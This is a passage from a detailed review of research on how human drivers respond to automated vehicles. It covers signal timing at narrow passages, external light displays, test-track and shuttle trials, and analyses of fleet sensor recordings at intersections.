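|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 5.6 m | 4.3 m | 14.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 11.1 m | 17.4 m | 33.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 18.6 m | 48.2 m | 71.8 m |

A fixed signalling distance that suits one speed can therefore be dangerous at another. If the AV signalled at 33.5 m to a driver doing 50 km/h, the driver would have only about 10 m left for braking after reacting. Stopping with the 5 m margin intact would take a deceleration of almost 10 m/s², which is roughly the most a car can achieve on a dry road.

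Under this rule, the drivers who hesitate most get the signal last, although they presumably need it most. A driver who slows down needs less distance to brake, so the AV waits longer before it signals. Rettenmaier and Bengler examined the 248 encounters in which participants met a version for the third time. In 49% of them, participants had braked before the AV signalled. In 28%, they had braked so early that they never came within 1.338 s of the braking point, so the AV fell back on signalling at the point where it had to start braking itself.

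Rettenmaier and Bengler conclude that the AV should signal earlier, which would spare drivers unnecessary braking. They add that if a driver brakes even before this earlier signal, the AV could go first. But the Braunschweig recordings showed that a driver who brakes is not necessarily giving way.

Participants' reaction time, from the signal to touching the accelerator, averaged 1.298 s, and Rettenmaier and Bengler regard the model as validated. That is somewhat generous, because the figure comes from participants who had met the same signals twice before, when the AV used both the display and the offset and gave way. They were also pressing the accelerator, whereas the model describes a driver who has to brake.

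They were also already looking at the AV, since there was little else to look at. A driver at 30 km/h who looks away for two seconds before responding would have less than 6 m to the passage by the time their foot reached the brake. Stopping before it would take about 6 m/s², three times the comfortable rate. The model's result is best treated as the latest acceptable moment to signal to an attentive driver. An earlier signal is safer for less attentive drivers, provided that the AV's manoeuvre has already been decided.

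### What if the AV changes its mind?

The Munich researchers ended the 2021 experiment by testing what happens when a signal turns out to be false. Participants came to a passage that was blocked only on the AV's side, so the law required the AV to wait. It began to give way 50 m from the passage, showed the green arrow and moved to the edge. At 30 m it stopped registering the participant's car, switched to the orange arrow, steered back to the middle of its lane and drove on.

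Fifteen of the 31 participants (48%) crashed. The crash rates after similar failures had been 95% in *After you?!* and 97% in *Communication via motion*, where the AV signalled only by its movement. Rettenmaier and Bengler attribute the improvement to the display, which showed the AV's new intention. The drop is too large to be chance, but the experiments had different participants, so the comparison can't establish that the display caused it.

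A crash rate of 48% is still very high, especially as all the participants noticed the failure and in theory had time to avoid a collision. By then they had met the AV 31 times, and it had always done what it signalled. Many had presumably started to accelerate and then had to reverse their decision. A display makes encounters more efficient by helping drivers decide quickly, but deciding quickly also leaves them more exposed to a crash when the AV does not do what it signalled.

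Moving to the edge commits the AV less firmly than it may seem to, because a car that has shifted a metre sideways can steer back within a second or two. The situation would remain dangerous even if a passenger in the AV stepped in, according to Rettenmaier and Bengler, who cite a study with linked simulators, *Multi-vehicle simulation in urban automated driving* (Feierle, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2020).

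In *After you?!*, participants who had experienced the failure took longer to get through later passages and rated the display as less useful and less acceptable. Their caution was reasonable, but it used up some of the time the display was meant to save.

Engineers can't rule out every sensor fault, but they could program an AV that loses sight of a car it has just let through to stay where it is until it has detected the car going past or has checked again that the passage is clear. A driver who trusted the green arrow would then be safe even though the AV had lost track of them. The AV would sometimes wait when no car was coming, but that seems a minor drawback.

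### Do displays help at intersections?

An AV can seldom move aside at an intersection, so a display can help more there. In *Investigating the Effects of External Communication and Automation Behavior on Manual Drivers*, Colley, Fabian and Rukzio (2022) tested one in virtual reality on 17 participants with an average age of about 24. The participant, an oncoming AV and a vehicle from the right all had to turn left at a four-way intersection without signs. This is a deadlock only under the strict reading of the German rules that participants were given in their instructions, since cars turning left from opposite directions can often pass in front of each other.

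The AV either went first or gave way. In half the encounters, it showed a moving arrow on its front and projected its intention onto the road. Participants spent an average of 7.9 s in the intersection with these signals and 10.6 s without them. A few very long crossings must have inflated the 10.6 s average, because its standard deviation was 18 s. The signals also lowered participants' mental workload and made them feel safer.

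All three crashes happened when the AV went first without signalling. But there were only 34 such encounters, so the difference between three crashes without the signals and none with them could easily be due to chance.

Participants felt less safe and had a higher workload when the AV gave way than when it went first. When the AV gives way, the driver has to act rather than just wait, and the vehicle on the right still has priority over them because the AV's signal means only that the AV itself will yield. Participants were also confused when the AV indicated a left turn while signalling that it would yield.

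The projection added less than the display. Participants noticed the projection in 73.5% of the encounters in which the AV used it. Colley, Fabian and Rukzio compare this with the first Munich experiment, in which drivers saw the display on the AV's grille better than the projection, especially from further away.

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger experiment with a similar deadlock. Forty participants took the roles of driver, cyclist and pedestrian in virtual reality. The AV always yielded, and in half the encounters a cyan light band on all four sides pulsed slowly. As drivers, participants entered the intersection after 13.8 s with the band and 15.1 s without it. Across the three roles, the band made participants feel safer, increased their trust and lowered their mental demand. These benefits remained when pedestrians stood at the roadside or cyclists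 crossed the driver's path.

The researchers wanted to test whether people understand the light without an explanation, but participants had already read that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The experiment therefore shows that one light can serve three kinds of road user who know what it means. It doesn't show that they would work out the meaning on their own, or how they would respond to an AV that was not going to yield.

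Some participants complained that the light came too late, because it blinked only after the AV had stopped. One thought that AVs with the band revealed their intention later than those without it. *eHMI for All* recommends signalling earlier, when the time to arrival (TTA) is 3 to 5 s, but did not test this timing. The recommendation agrees with the Munich model, in which a driver at 30 km/h is 33.5 m, or about 4 s, from the passage when the AV signals.

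### On the vehicle or beside the road?

A display on an AV is useful only if the driver is looking at the AV. Lingam, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *eHMI on the Vehicle or on the Infrastructure?*, compared a light on the AV's roof with one beside the road, like a traffic light. In a simulator, 43 participants turned right at T-intersections while an AV approached from the left. The AV came into view when they were 70 m from the intersection. Participants knew in advance that green meant the AV would slow down for them and purple meant it would not.

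| When the AV did not yield | No light | Light on the AV | Light beside the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's speed fell below 30 km/h after | 4.2 s | 3.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Participant entered the intersection after | 6.9 s | 7.2 s | 7.8 s |
| Participant went ahead of the AV | 21% | 13% | 15% |
| The two passed within 2 s of each other | 57% | 60% | 43% |

The light on the AV and the roadside light both made participants slow down sooner, but only the roadside light significantly reduced close encounters. Fewer participants went ahead of the AV with either light than without one, though these differences could be due to chance. When the AV yielded, participants failed to go first in 29 of 215 encounters without a light, 6 with the light on the AV and 5 with the roadside light. Lingam and colleagues did not analyse these encounters further because the AV's speed varied between intersections.

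The roadside light's advantage may come mostly from its timing, not its location. Participants could see it before the AV came into view, and they were already driving more slowly when the AV appeared. It also stayed purple after the AV had passed, while the roof light went out, which gave participants a reason to hold back longer. This extra delay can be seen as either caution or lost time.

Twenty-three participants preferred the light on the AV's roof, 18 preferred the roadside light and two preferred no light. Those who liked the roof light said it was obvious which car it referred to, whereas a roadside light would become unclear with several AVs around. Supporters of the roadside light liked not having to search for a moving car. One participant said that with growing confidence "you tend to forget to look at" the car, which is worrying given the Munich failures.

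### What if another vehicle blocks the view?

At a narrow passage, the AV may be second in a line of oncoming cars, with its display partly hidden by the first. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information*, propose sending the message by radio to the other driver's dashboard as well. A dashboard message reaches the right driver even when another car blocks the view, and other drivers can't mistake it for an offer to them. However, the driver has to work out which of the approaching vehicles sent it.

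Twenty-four participants watched six-second videos in which a car drove through the passage ahead of an AV that either stopped or followed it. The AV projected its message onto the road, sent it to the dashboard, did both, or did neither. The combination was the favorite of 58% of participants when the AV gave way and 75% when it did not. Only 8% preferred the dashboard alone in either case.

The ratings support the combination less strongly than these preferences do. When the AV gave way, participants rated the combination clearer than the dashboard message alone, but not significantly better than the projection alone on any question. The car in front hid the AV only partly, so participants could still see part of the projection. The dashboard message should help most when the driver can't see the AV's message at all, which the videos did not test. Sending a message to the dashboard also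 requires both vehicles to have compatible radios, which rules out most older cars.

### Are displays necessary?

In 2022, De Winter and Dodou surveyed the arguments for and against external displays. One argument against them is that pedestrians rely mainly on how an AV moves, so a display isn't needed to make up for the missing driver. Much of the evidence on drivers supports this argument. Human drivers rarely use explicit signals at narrow passages, and participants in Leeds rated the AV's lateral offset as important more often than anything else about it.

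Supporters of displays reply that movement is sometimes unclear or impossible. The display in Leeds helped most when the AV braked without moving over. In such cases, or at a deadlock, an AV cannot signal well by moving. Decision times in Munich were also shorter with the display, even when the AV did move over. But the experiments give much weaker evidence that displays prevent crashes than that they speed up decisions. Many of the experiments also compared a display with an AV that signalled poorly by its movement, which makes the display look more necessary than it might be on an AV that moved well.

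De Winter and Dodou's other objection is that there are many designs and no standard. The experiments described here illustrate the problem:

| Experiment | AV gives way | AV goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2020 and 2021 | Green arrow | Orange arrow |
| Colley, Fabian and Rukzio, 2022 | Red arrow | Green arrow |
| Leeds, 2023 | Cyan band | No light |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | Red oval | Green arrow |
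| Lingam and colleagues, 2024 | Green light | Purple light |
| *eHMI for All*, 2026 | Cyan band | Not tested |

In two of these designs, a green signal meant that the participant could go, while in two others it meant that the AV was going. A driver who had learned the Munich arrows could therefore drive into the path of an AV that used the opposite code. One participant in the 2022 deadlock experiment said they couldn't tell whether red referred to them or to the vehicle across the street. In most of the experiments, participants learned the meaning beforehand, so the results show how displays work once drivers know the code.

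*eHMI for All* answers this objection by arguing for a single light for everyone, which would be easier to standardise and learn. Cyan has an advantage because, unlike red and amber, it has no existing meaning in traffic. A light that only means "I am yielding" also avoids the question of whom a red or green arrow addresses. But if drivers see no light, the AV could be going first, still undecided or not fitted with a display. Researchers have fitted displays to real vehicles, including Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues' disguised car, but a common code would have to work among many vehicles without one.

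## What did experiments with real vehicles find?

In a few experiments, drivers in real cars met a real vehicle that drove itself or appeared to. These experiments were small, but the other vehicle had its true size and weight, and a misjudgement could damage both cars.

### A display on a car with a hidden driver

In the 2023 test-track study, Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues fixed a panel of LEDs to the radiator grille of their disguised Volkswagen. Two white bars that moved inwards and merged meant the car would slow down, and a white bar that kept spreading outwards meant it would go first. The panel stayed dark in a third of the runs. The 24 participants met each version three times at the narrow passage, in a mixed order.

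The hidden driver approached cautiously when the display signalled that the car would slow down, held a constant speed and drove more assertively when it signalled that the car would go, and drove neutrally when it was off. She also left the participants enough time and distance to make the deciding move. Unlike the scripted vehicles in the simulator studies of narrow passages, the car could react to what the participants did.

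| What the disguised car did | Participant went first | Participant waited |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled slowing, drove cautiously | 64 of 72 runs (89%) | 8 |
| Display off, drove neutrally | 32 of 72 runs (44%) | 40 |
| Signalled going, drove assertively | 19 of 72 runs (26%) | 53 |

The odds that a participant went first were about ten times as high when the car signalled slowing as when the display was off, and a little under half as high when it signalled going. (The paper's text reverses some of these results, but its odds ratios agree with the counts in its table.)

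It is unclear how much of this was due to the display, because the driving style always changed with it. The German training-ground experiment used human-driven cars with no display. Participants there went first in 83% of runs when the other driver came to a clear stop and 31% when that driver held speed, which is close to the 89% and 26% here. The speeds and participants differed, so the similarity may be partly chance, but the car's movement alone could plausibly account for most of the gap between 89% and 26%.

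Matching the display to the movement is good design. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer cite international guidance that a display should not contradict the vehicle's motion. But the experiment would have been better if it had also included a cautious and an assertive approach with the display off. With three runs of each, at about three and a half minutes per run, this would have added roughly 20 minutes per participant.

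Participants had also learned what both animations meant before the first run, so the study can't show whether a driver without that explanation would understand two merging bars. Even with the explanation, at least one participant misread each animation.

### What did the drivers go by?

After every run, the experimenter asked participants how they had decided. When participants had acted in line with the display, about half of the reasons they gave were about the display itself. This was 26 of 48 reasons when they waited for a car that signalled it was going, and 35 of 70 when they went ahead of a car that signalled it was slowing. Most of the other reasons were about how the car moved.

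With the display off, 42 of the 67 reasons participants gave concerned the car's speed, its distance or its position on the road. They went when the car slowed or stopped. They were more likely to let it through if it reached the parked cars first, and insisted on going if they had arrived first. They assumed it would come through if it drove in the middle of the road and wait if it kept to the right. Human drivers use much the same cues when they meet each other at narrow passages.

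However, the dark display also influenced participants. In 11 of the 67 reasons, they mentioned being unsure because the display was off, mostly when they had waited. Others took the dark display to mean that the car would drive defensively, and went. The runs without a signal therefore show how people respond to a car when they know its display is switched off. They might have hesitated less in front of a car that never had a display, in which case the comparison overstates the display's usefulness.

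In five runs, participants thought the car was approaching too fast, given that its display signalled it would slow down. They felt unsure but trusted the display and went. Another participant noticed a mismatch and waited. These few runs are the closest the study comes to separating the effect of the display from that of the car's movement. They suggest that some drivers will follow a display even when the car's speed seems to contradict it. The failure tests in the Munich simulator showed that this would be dangerous if the display were wrong.

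Of the 24 participants, 23 found the display helpful. Eleven wanted colours, particularly red and green, but they disagreed about whether the colours should describe what the car was doing or tell the other driver what to do.

They also rated how considerate the car seemed on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.4 when the car signalled slowing, 5.2 when it signalled going and 4.9 with the display off. Only the ratings for signalling slowing and for the display off differed reliably from each other, so claiming priority did not make the car seem less considerate than giving no signal. Trust did not differ detectably between the three versions, but the questionnaire was designed mainly for people riding in an AV and may have missed a difference.

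### Drivers who tested the car

Some participants wanted to find out what the car could do. This accounted for eight of the 23 reasons participants gave for going ahead of a car that signalled it would go first. Those who went ahead for this reason were pleased when the car waited for them. Two others held back when the car was giving way, to see how it would react.

In one run, both drivers crept forward to see who would commit first. Twice, the hidden driver had to reverse out of the narrow part because the participant changed their mind and insisted on going. An AV on a residential street might not be able to reverse, because another car could be close behind it.

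The setting probably encouraged such experiments. At 12 km/h a car can stop comfortably in less than 3 m, and nine participants said they had trusted the car from the start because nothing dangerous could happen in a controlled test. A driver on the way to work has less time to experiment and more to lose. Still, the participants scored low on a self-report questionnaire about aggressive driving, so curiosity was enough to make them test the car.

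The behaviour of those who were testing the car also affects the counts. If they had trusted its signal, they would have waited more often when it signalled that it would go, and the difference between the bottom two rows of the table would have been larger.

Eleven of the 24 participants said afterwards that where nobody clearly has right of way, they wanted an AV always to give way, and 13 wanted it to adapt to the other driver. One participant thought an AV should insist on its rights so that people would be less likely to take advantage of it.

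### How well does the disguise work?

None of the participants suspected that someone was driving from the front seat, although a few wondered whether a person was controlling the car remotely or sitting in the back. A Wizard-of-Oz study can only show how people respond to automation if they believe the car is driving itself.

The method has practical drawbacks. The hidden driver could not see well enough through her costume at sunset, so the researchers stopped before then. They collected data for a month, through fog, heavy rain and snowstorms, and during one storm had to clear the display after every run. A more basic problem is that the driver knew which signal her car was showing and could watch what the participant was doing. The researchers have not analysed how she drove, so it is hard to know how consistent her three driving styles were, whereas software in a simulator would have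 repeated them exactly.

On public roads, people may not notice that a vehicle looks driverless, even when the disguise is convincing. Lee and Domeyer's editorial introduces 15 studies from 2024 and 2025, two of which used hidden drivers in real vehicles around pedestrians or cyclists. In one, only 18.7% of road users identified the vehicle as automated. In the other, 30% of cyclists noticed that the driver's seat was empty, and 98% did once the experimenters prompted them. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants what they were about to meet, but drivers in ordinary traffic aren't told.

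Researchers have rarely used the method to study drivers. For *On face value* (2025), Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed more than ten hours of a "ghost driver" vehicle on the road, but they were studying pedestrians. All three studies of drivers and AVs in Lee and Domeyer's collection used simulators. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues considered it ethically impossible to run their own experiment in uncontrolled traffic because it depends on two cars heading for the same gap.

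### Two cars turning left at once

Two cars turning left from opposite directions can often pass in front of each other, but if they first drive past each other and then turn, their paths cross and one has to wait. Drivers can't always tell in advance which of these will happen.

Portouli, Nathanael and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of external HMI for automated vehicles (AVs) on drivers’ ability*, created this situation at a four-way junction. Lingam and colleagues describe the study as a test-track experiment. It had forty drivers in two groups. Both groups met a conventional car and a vehicle that the researchers presented as automated, but only one group saw a display on the latter signalling that it would yield.

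Drivers who saw the signal kept a higher speed in front of the AV and finished their turn sooner. They also rated themselves higher at working out what the AV intended before coming to a full stop. The two groups had performed similarly with the conventional car, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group being bolder or more skilled.

This comparison is stronger evidence for the display itself than the counts at the narrow passage, because the situation was the same with and without a signal. But it applies only to yielding, and at the higher speed drivers would have less room to stop if the signal were false.

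A more recent experiment used the same manoeuvre with a car that actually drove itself. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) tested an automated Renault Zoé against a human driver on a track near Versailles, at an unsignalled junction with lanes only 3.15 m wide.

The Zoé's software treats the encounter as a game in which each vehicle chooses a path and a speed. Every plan has a cost, Q, which rises with danger, jerky movement and travel time. Suppose that the AV has plan s_a and the software expects the human to follow plan s_h. The most the AV could save by changing its own plan is

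Δ_a = Q_a(s_a, s_h) − the lowest Q_a(s′, s_h)

where s′ stands for any other plan open to the AV that does not collide with s_h. The software works out the same figure, Δ_h, for the human driver and searches for the pair of plans with the smallest total

J = Δ_a + Δ_h

When J is zero, neither driver could do better by changing only their own plan, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The search took less than 50 milliseconds on average, even with 160 possible plans for each vehicle. A car at 30 km/h covers about 40 cm in that time. To be this fast, the software checks only a random sample of the alternatives, so a better plan may exist even when the result is zero.

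Naidja and colleagues describe two encounters. In the first, the AV predicted after about 2 s that the human driver would clear the junction before the AV arrived, and it slowed to about 2 m/s (7 km/h). The human driver slowed, then accelerated and left the shared area at 5.9 s. The AV crossed at about 6.8 s without having stopped. In the second, the human driver was still far away, so the AV went first, slowing to 3.5 m/s for the turn.

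In the first encounter, the AV rolled slowly towards the junction. This behaviour made drivers hesitate in the New York experiment, but here the human driver went ahead without apparent trouble, perhaps because the AV had slowed down early. Two encounters can show only that the software works in a real car. Naidja and colleagues report no ratings from the human driver and no comparison with a simpler controller.

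The software also models the human driver as having much the same goals as the AV, namely a safe, smooth and quick turn. The participants who forced a disguised car to reverse had a different goal, so a planner of this kind might predict their behavior badly.

### Shuttles in public traffic

Researchers in Austria tested displays on automated shuttles, which are small self-driving buses. They began on a test track in November 2019, with screens showing icons, arrows and countdowns. They ended the trial early, after ten pedestrians and only four car drivers had taken part (Mirnig, Gärtner and colleagues, 2022, *External communication of automated shuttles*).

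At a T-junction, the shuttle came from the right and so had right of way, but only one of the drivers let it go first. The screens were hard to see from an angle, and drivers kept looking elsewhere, so they seldom saw a whole animation. The shuttle also switched on its hazard lights by default during gentle stops, and the researchers could not turn this off. Drivers who said they had noticed the signals probably meant the screens and hazard lights together. Some participants behaved unrealistically around the shuttle because they were curious about it, as some did with the disguised Volkswagen.

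The researchers concluded that a driver must be able to read a display at a glance, and replaced the screens with a strip of lights that ran below the windscreen and around the corners of the shuttle. In an earlier online survey of 83 people, light bars had been the least popular of three designs. Respondents could study each picture for as long as they liked, which may explain why they preferred designs that drivers on the track had no time to read.

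Mirnig, Gärtner and colleagues (2021), in *Stop or Go?*, then tested the light strip in public traffic. Between November 2020 and February 2021, one shuttle ran in the small town of Koppl, near Salzburg, and another in Seestadt Aspern, a district of Vienna. In one design, the strip turned green when the shuttle was slowing to yield and red when it was accelerating to go first. In the other, light blue animations that emptied and filled gave the same signals. For comparison, the shuttles also ran with the strip off. The other drivers had not been recruited for the study.

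Observers recorded who yielded to whom at junctions and whether anybody had to break off a manoeuvre, for instance by braking suddenly. They compared each outcome with what should have happened. Both designs reduced conflicts somewhat, but less than the researchers had expected, because most encounters went well even with the strip off. The shuttle's position and how it drove seemed to matter more than they had expected.

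A display can help only where drivers would otherwise make mistakes. In the disguised Volkswagen experiment and the left-turn experiment by Portouli and colleagues, the researchers timed the two cars to meet so that it was unclear who should go first. On a shuttle route, vehicles meet at varying intervals, and often one is clearly ahead. Austria was also under a partial lockdown during part of the shuttle study, so there were very few pedestrians and cyclists to complicate these encounters.

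The high success rate also limits the study's other findings. The researchers had feared that drivers would sometimes read the red light as an order to stop and sometimes as a sign that the shuttle was stopping. They found no significant increase in failures with red and green lights, but there were so few failures overall that occasional confusion would have been hard to detect.

The two designs also performed about equally well. Mirnig and colleagues suggest that having a light on the front that drew attention to the shuttle mattered more than the light's design. If so, drivers may have benefited from noticing the shuttle sooner, without working out what the light meant. A strip that lit up the same way whatever the shuttle was about to do would have tested this.

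## What do recordings of automated vehicles in traffic show?

Drivers in ordinary traffic meet AVs without instructions or practice runs. Three companies that developed self-driving cars, Waymo, Lyft and Argo AI, published sensor recordings from their fleets driving autonomously on US streets. The recordings give the position and speed of the AV and the vehicles around it ten times a second. Passengers have also posted many hours of video taken inside AVs.

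### Finding encounters at all-way stops

Rahmani, Xu and colleagues searched the Waymo and Lyft recordings for encounters at all-way stops (*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, 2024; final version 2025). Waymo's recordings cover about 570 hours of driving by electric Jaguars in six cities, and Lyft's cover more than 1,000 hours by 20 converted Ford Fusions in Palo Alto, California. Both kinds of car had conspicuous roof sensors.

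Rahmani and colleagues began their search with the stop signs on the digital maps that accompany the recordings. They grouped signs that were all within 45 m of each other, and kept a group if it had at least three signs and one on every approach. They used these criteria to exclude intersections where one road has priority, because they wanted encounters that the drivers had to settle themselves.

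They then looked for pairs of vehicles whose paths crossed or merged. A pair counted as a conflict if the second vehicle reached the shared point less than 10 s after the first had left it, and at least one of them had changed speed by more than 3 m/s. An earlier study had used a limit of 5 s, but AVs that merged after a human driver often took longer. The search produced 2,609 conflicts: 1,639 between two human drivers, 497 in which an AV went before a human driver and 473 in which an AV went after one.

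The speed criterion is weak at an all-way stop because every driver has to brake for the sign. Two cars that each stop and then cross 9 s apart would count as a conflict even if neither had affected the other. Some of the 2,609 pairs were therefore probably not interactions in Markkula and colleagues' sense.

### Four measures of an encounter

Rahmani and colleagues measured how closely the second vehicle followed the first through the intersection, how hard it might have had to brake, and which of the two had seemed likely to arrive first:

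- Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the first vehicle leaving the shared point and the second reaching it.
- Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before a crash if neither vehicle changes course or speed. For crossing vehicles, the researchers used the second vehicle's distance from the shared point divided by its speed, which is the same as its TTA. For merging vehicles, they divided the distance by the difference between the two speeds. They kept the lowest value from each encounter.
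- Maximum required deceleration (MRD) is the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed, at any moment before the first had passed, to stop short of the shared point.
- Time advantage (TA) is how much sooner the vehicle that went first would have arrived if both had kept their present speeds.

The last two have simple formulas:

MRD = the highest value of v² ÷ (2 × d)

TA = d₂ ÷ v₂ − d₁ ÷ v₁

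In the first formula, v is the second vehicle's speed and d is its distance from the shared point. A car 20 m away at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) would need to brake at about 0.8 m/s². In the second formula, 1 and 2 stand for the vehicles that went first and second. If both are travelling at 5 m/s, with vehicle 1 20 m from the shared point and vehicle 2 15 m from it, the time advantage is 3 − 4 = −1 s. The negative value means that the vehicle that went first had been on course to arrive second.

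The averages for PET and required braking were as follows:

| Recordings and type of conflict | PET, two humans | PET, AV first | PET, AV second | Required braking, two humans | Required braking, AV first | Required braking, AV second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 4.08 s | 3.83 s | 5.33 s | 0.53 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Waymo, merging | 3.97 s | 3.43 s | 4.73 s | 0.58 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
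| Lyft, crossing | 4.68 s | 3.85 s | 7.35 s | 0.61 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |
| Lyft, merging | 4.62 s | 3.33 s | 7.08 s | 0.59 m/s² | 0.85 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² |

An AV that went second left a longer gap than a human driver did in the same position, by about 1 s for Waymo and 2.5 s for Lyft.

Human drivers who went second came through sooner after an AV than after another human driver. This difference was clear in the Lyft recordings and less certain in Waymo's. Their lowest time to collision was also shorter, by 0.6 to 1.3 s, and the braking they might have needed was harder. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers braked late because they could not tell whether the AV was yielding or going. They find it paradoxical that cautious AVs could lead human drivers into unsafe situations.

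There is little sign of danger in these figures, however. The highest average in the table is 0.89 m/s², less than half of what Rettenmaier and Bengler considered comfortable braking at a narrow passage. There is also a simpler explanation for the shorter gaps. PET starts when the first vehicle leaves the shared point, so an AV that pulls away slowly leaves late and shortens the gap, even if the next driver behaves just as they would behind any other vehicle. Lyft's vehicles accelerated more gently from a standstill than Waymo's vehicles or human drivers did, and the gaps behind them shortened the most.

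### Did drivers behave more consistently with AVs?

Rahmani and colleagues also found that human drivers' PET varied less when they followed an AV through the intersection than when they followed another human. In Lyft's crossing conflicts, for example, the standard deviation of PET was 1.28 s behind an AV and 2.18 s behind a human driver. In Waymo's merging conflicts, it was 0.97 s behind an AV and 1.88 s behind a human driver. The researchers suggest that AVs might make traffic more uniform, though they say this needs testing on more data.

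The result may reflect how the AVs behave more than how the human drivers do. PET depends on both vehicles, and an encounter with an AV involves one human driver instead of two. If every AV in a fleet leaves the intersection in much the same way, PET will vary less even if the human drivers who go second differ as much as before. Required braking, which depends more directly on the second driver, was about as variable behind AVs as behind humans in three of the four comparisons. Human drivers' acceleration was more variable when they set off after a Lyft vehicle than after a human-driven one.

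Measurement error could also contribute. An AV records its own movement precisely but estimates everyone else's from its sensors, so an encounter between two human drivers contains two estimated paths, while an encounter with the AV contains only one.

### How did the two fleets differ?

According to Rahmani and colleagues, Waymo's vehicles drove more like people and Lyft's more cautiously. Waymo's vehicles left shorter gaps and, when they went second, crossed the shared point at about the same speed as human drivers (6.3 m/s, compared with 6.5 m/s). Lyft's crossed more slowly than human drivers (5.2 m/s, compared with 5.9 m/s).

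Waymo's vehicles went first more often than Lyft's in conflicts with human drivers. Waymo's went first in 149 of 291 crossing conflicts (51%) and 135 of 183 merging conflicts (74%), while Lyft's went first in 62 of 155 crossing conflicts (40%) and 151 of 341 merging conflicts (44%). These figures can't prove that Waymo's vehicles were more assertive, because they don't show who arrived first and the two fleets drove in different places.

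Rahmani and colleagues go further and conclude that human drivers took advantage of Lyft's caution. One reason is that Lyft vehicles that went second had a higher required deceleration than Waymo's, which could mean that drivers forced them to brake. But the Lyft figure for crossing conflicts, 0.65 m/s², is hardly above the 0.61 m/s² for conflicts between two human drivers in the same recordings, so it is little evidence that drivers treated Lyft vehicles worse than they treated each other.

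The other reason is that drivers who went ahead of a Lyft vehicle more often had a negative time advantage beforehand, which might mean that they had sped up to get in front. This measure is hard to interpret at a stop sign, because a car standing at the line has a speed of zero. Its projected arrival time is therefore infinite, and any car still rolling towards the intersection counts as being ahead of it. A driver who arrives first, stops as the law requires and then goes would have a negative time advantage for part of the encounter without having taken anyone's turn.

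The statistical contrast between the fleets is also weaker than it looks. The researchers compared the time advantages in encounters where the AV went first with those where the human did. At crossings, the two cumulative distributions differed by at most 13 percentage points for Waymo and 18 for Lyft, and only the Lyft difference was significant (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.825 for Waymo). A p-value as high as 0.825 for a 13-point difference implies that each group had only a few dozen observations, so a real difference in Waymo's encounters could easily have gone undetected.

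### Do the Argoverse recordings agree?

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2*, made a similar comparison using recordings from Argo AI's vehicles in six US cities. They found 5,337 crossing encounters that involved an AV and 16,094 that did not, including encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Their selection criteria were stricter in one respect, since the second road user normally had to pass within 5 s of the first. But they included all kinds of intersections, even those where one vehicle clearly had right of way. Rahmani and colleagues criticise this choice because drivers do not have to negotiate when a rule already settles the order.

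Li, Jiao and colleagues took more care to make a fair comparison. They warn that an AV's recordings may show it in different traffic from the human drivers around it, and that this difference can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. So they checked that encounters with and without AVs were similar in the first vehicle's speed and the side from which the second vehicle came.

They also measured how efficiently each pair of vehicles got through. They supposed that the same encounter kept repeating, with vehicles from the two directions taking turns, and calculated the shortest interval between repeats that would keep one pair from delaying the next. Dividing 3,600 s by this interval gives the flow in vehicles per lane per hour. When a vehicle crossed oncoming traffic, the interval averaged 5.53 s for two human drivers and 6.50 s when an AV went second.

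| Crossing conflict | PET, two humans | PET, AV first | PET, AV second | Flow, two humans | Flow, AV first | Flow, AV second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles came from opposite directions and their paths crossed (mostly left turns) | 3.25 s | 3.17 s | 4.15 s | 675 | 651 | 563 |
| Vehicles came from crossing roads and left on crossing roads | 3.45 s | 3.87 s | 4.06 s | 643 | 611 | 577 |
| Vehicles came from crossing roads and left in opposite directions | 3.71 s | 3.87 s | 4.00 s | 617 | 593 | 572 |

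The Argoverse results agree with those from Waymo and Lyft on how the AVs behaved. AVs that went second waited longer than human drivers did, and always came through at least 2 s after the other vehicle. They also braked earlier and more gently. Across all crossing conflicts, the calculated flow was 13.5% lower when an AV went second than with two human drivers, and 4.3% lower when it went first. These figures assume an endless series of identical encounters, so they show how slow the AVs were but don't predict how much flow a real intersection would lose.

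The two studies disagree about the human drivers. Li, Jiao and colleagues found no significant difference in PET or braking between drivers who went after an AV and those who went after another human. For left turns, the gap behind an AV was only 0.08 s shorter. They suggest that one reason may be that a driver meets an AV just once at an intersection and has no time to learn how it drives.

Their test excluded gaps of 4 s or more, though, so it could not detect drivers who waited unusually long after an AV. Where both vehicles stayed on crossing roads, the average gap was 0.42 s longer behind an AV, but the test found no difference in gaps under 4 s.

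The disagreement may come from the choice of intersections, the fleets or the methods. The Argoverse study is better evidence on whether drivers changed their behaviour, because of its checks on speed and direction. The Waymo and Lyft study is closer to the situation in question, because no road at its intersections had priority. Both studies come from the same department at Delft University of Technology and share an author, so their agreement on a finding is not fully independent confirmation. Neither study could observe whether drivers recognised the AVs.

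### What do videos of single encounters add?

Averages can hide encounters that went badly. In one of the Argoverse recordings, a human driver was going straight and an AV was turning left across the driver's path. The human had priority, but both vehicles slowed and the AV went first. By Li, Jiao and colleagues' measure, the part of the encounter before the AV passed took 5.7 s, compared with a typical time of about 2.5 s. The positions and speeds show the hesitation, but not whether either vehicle seemed to be offering to let the other go first.

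For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while testing self-driving cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). They studied short excerpts in depth instead of counting events across all of the footage.

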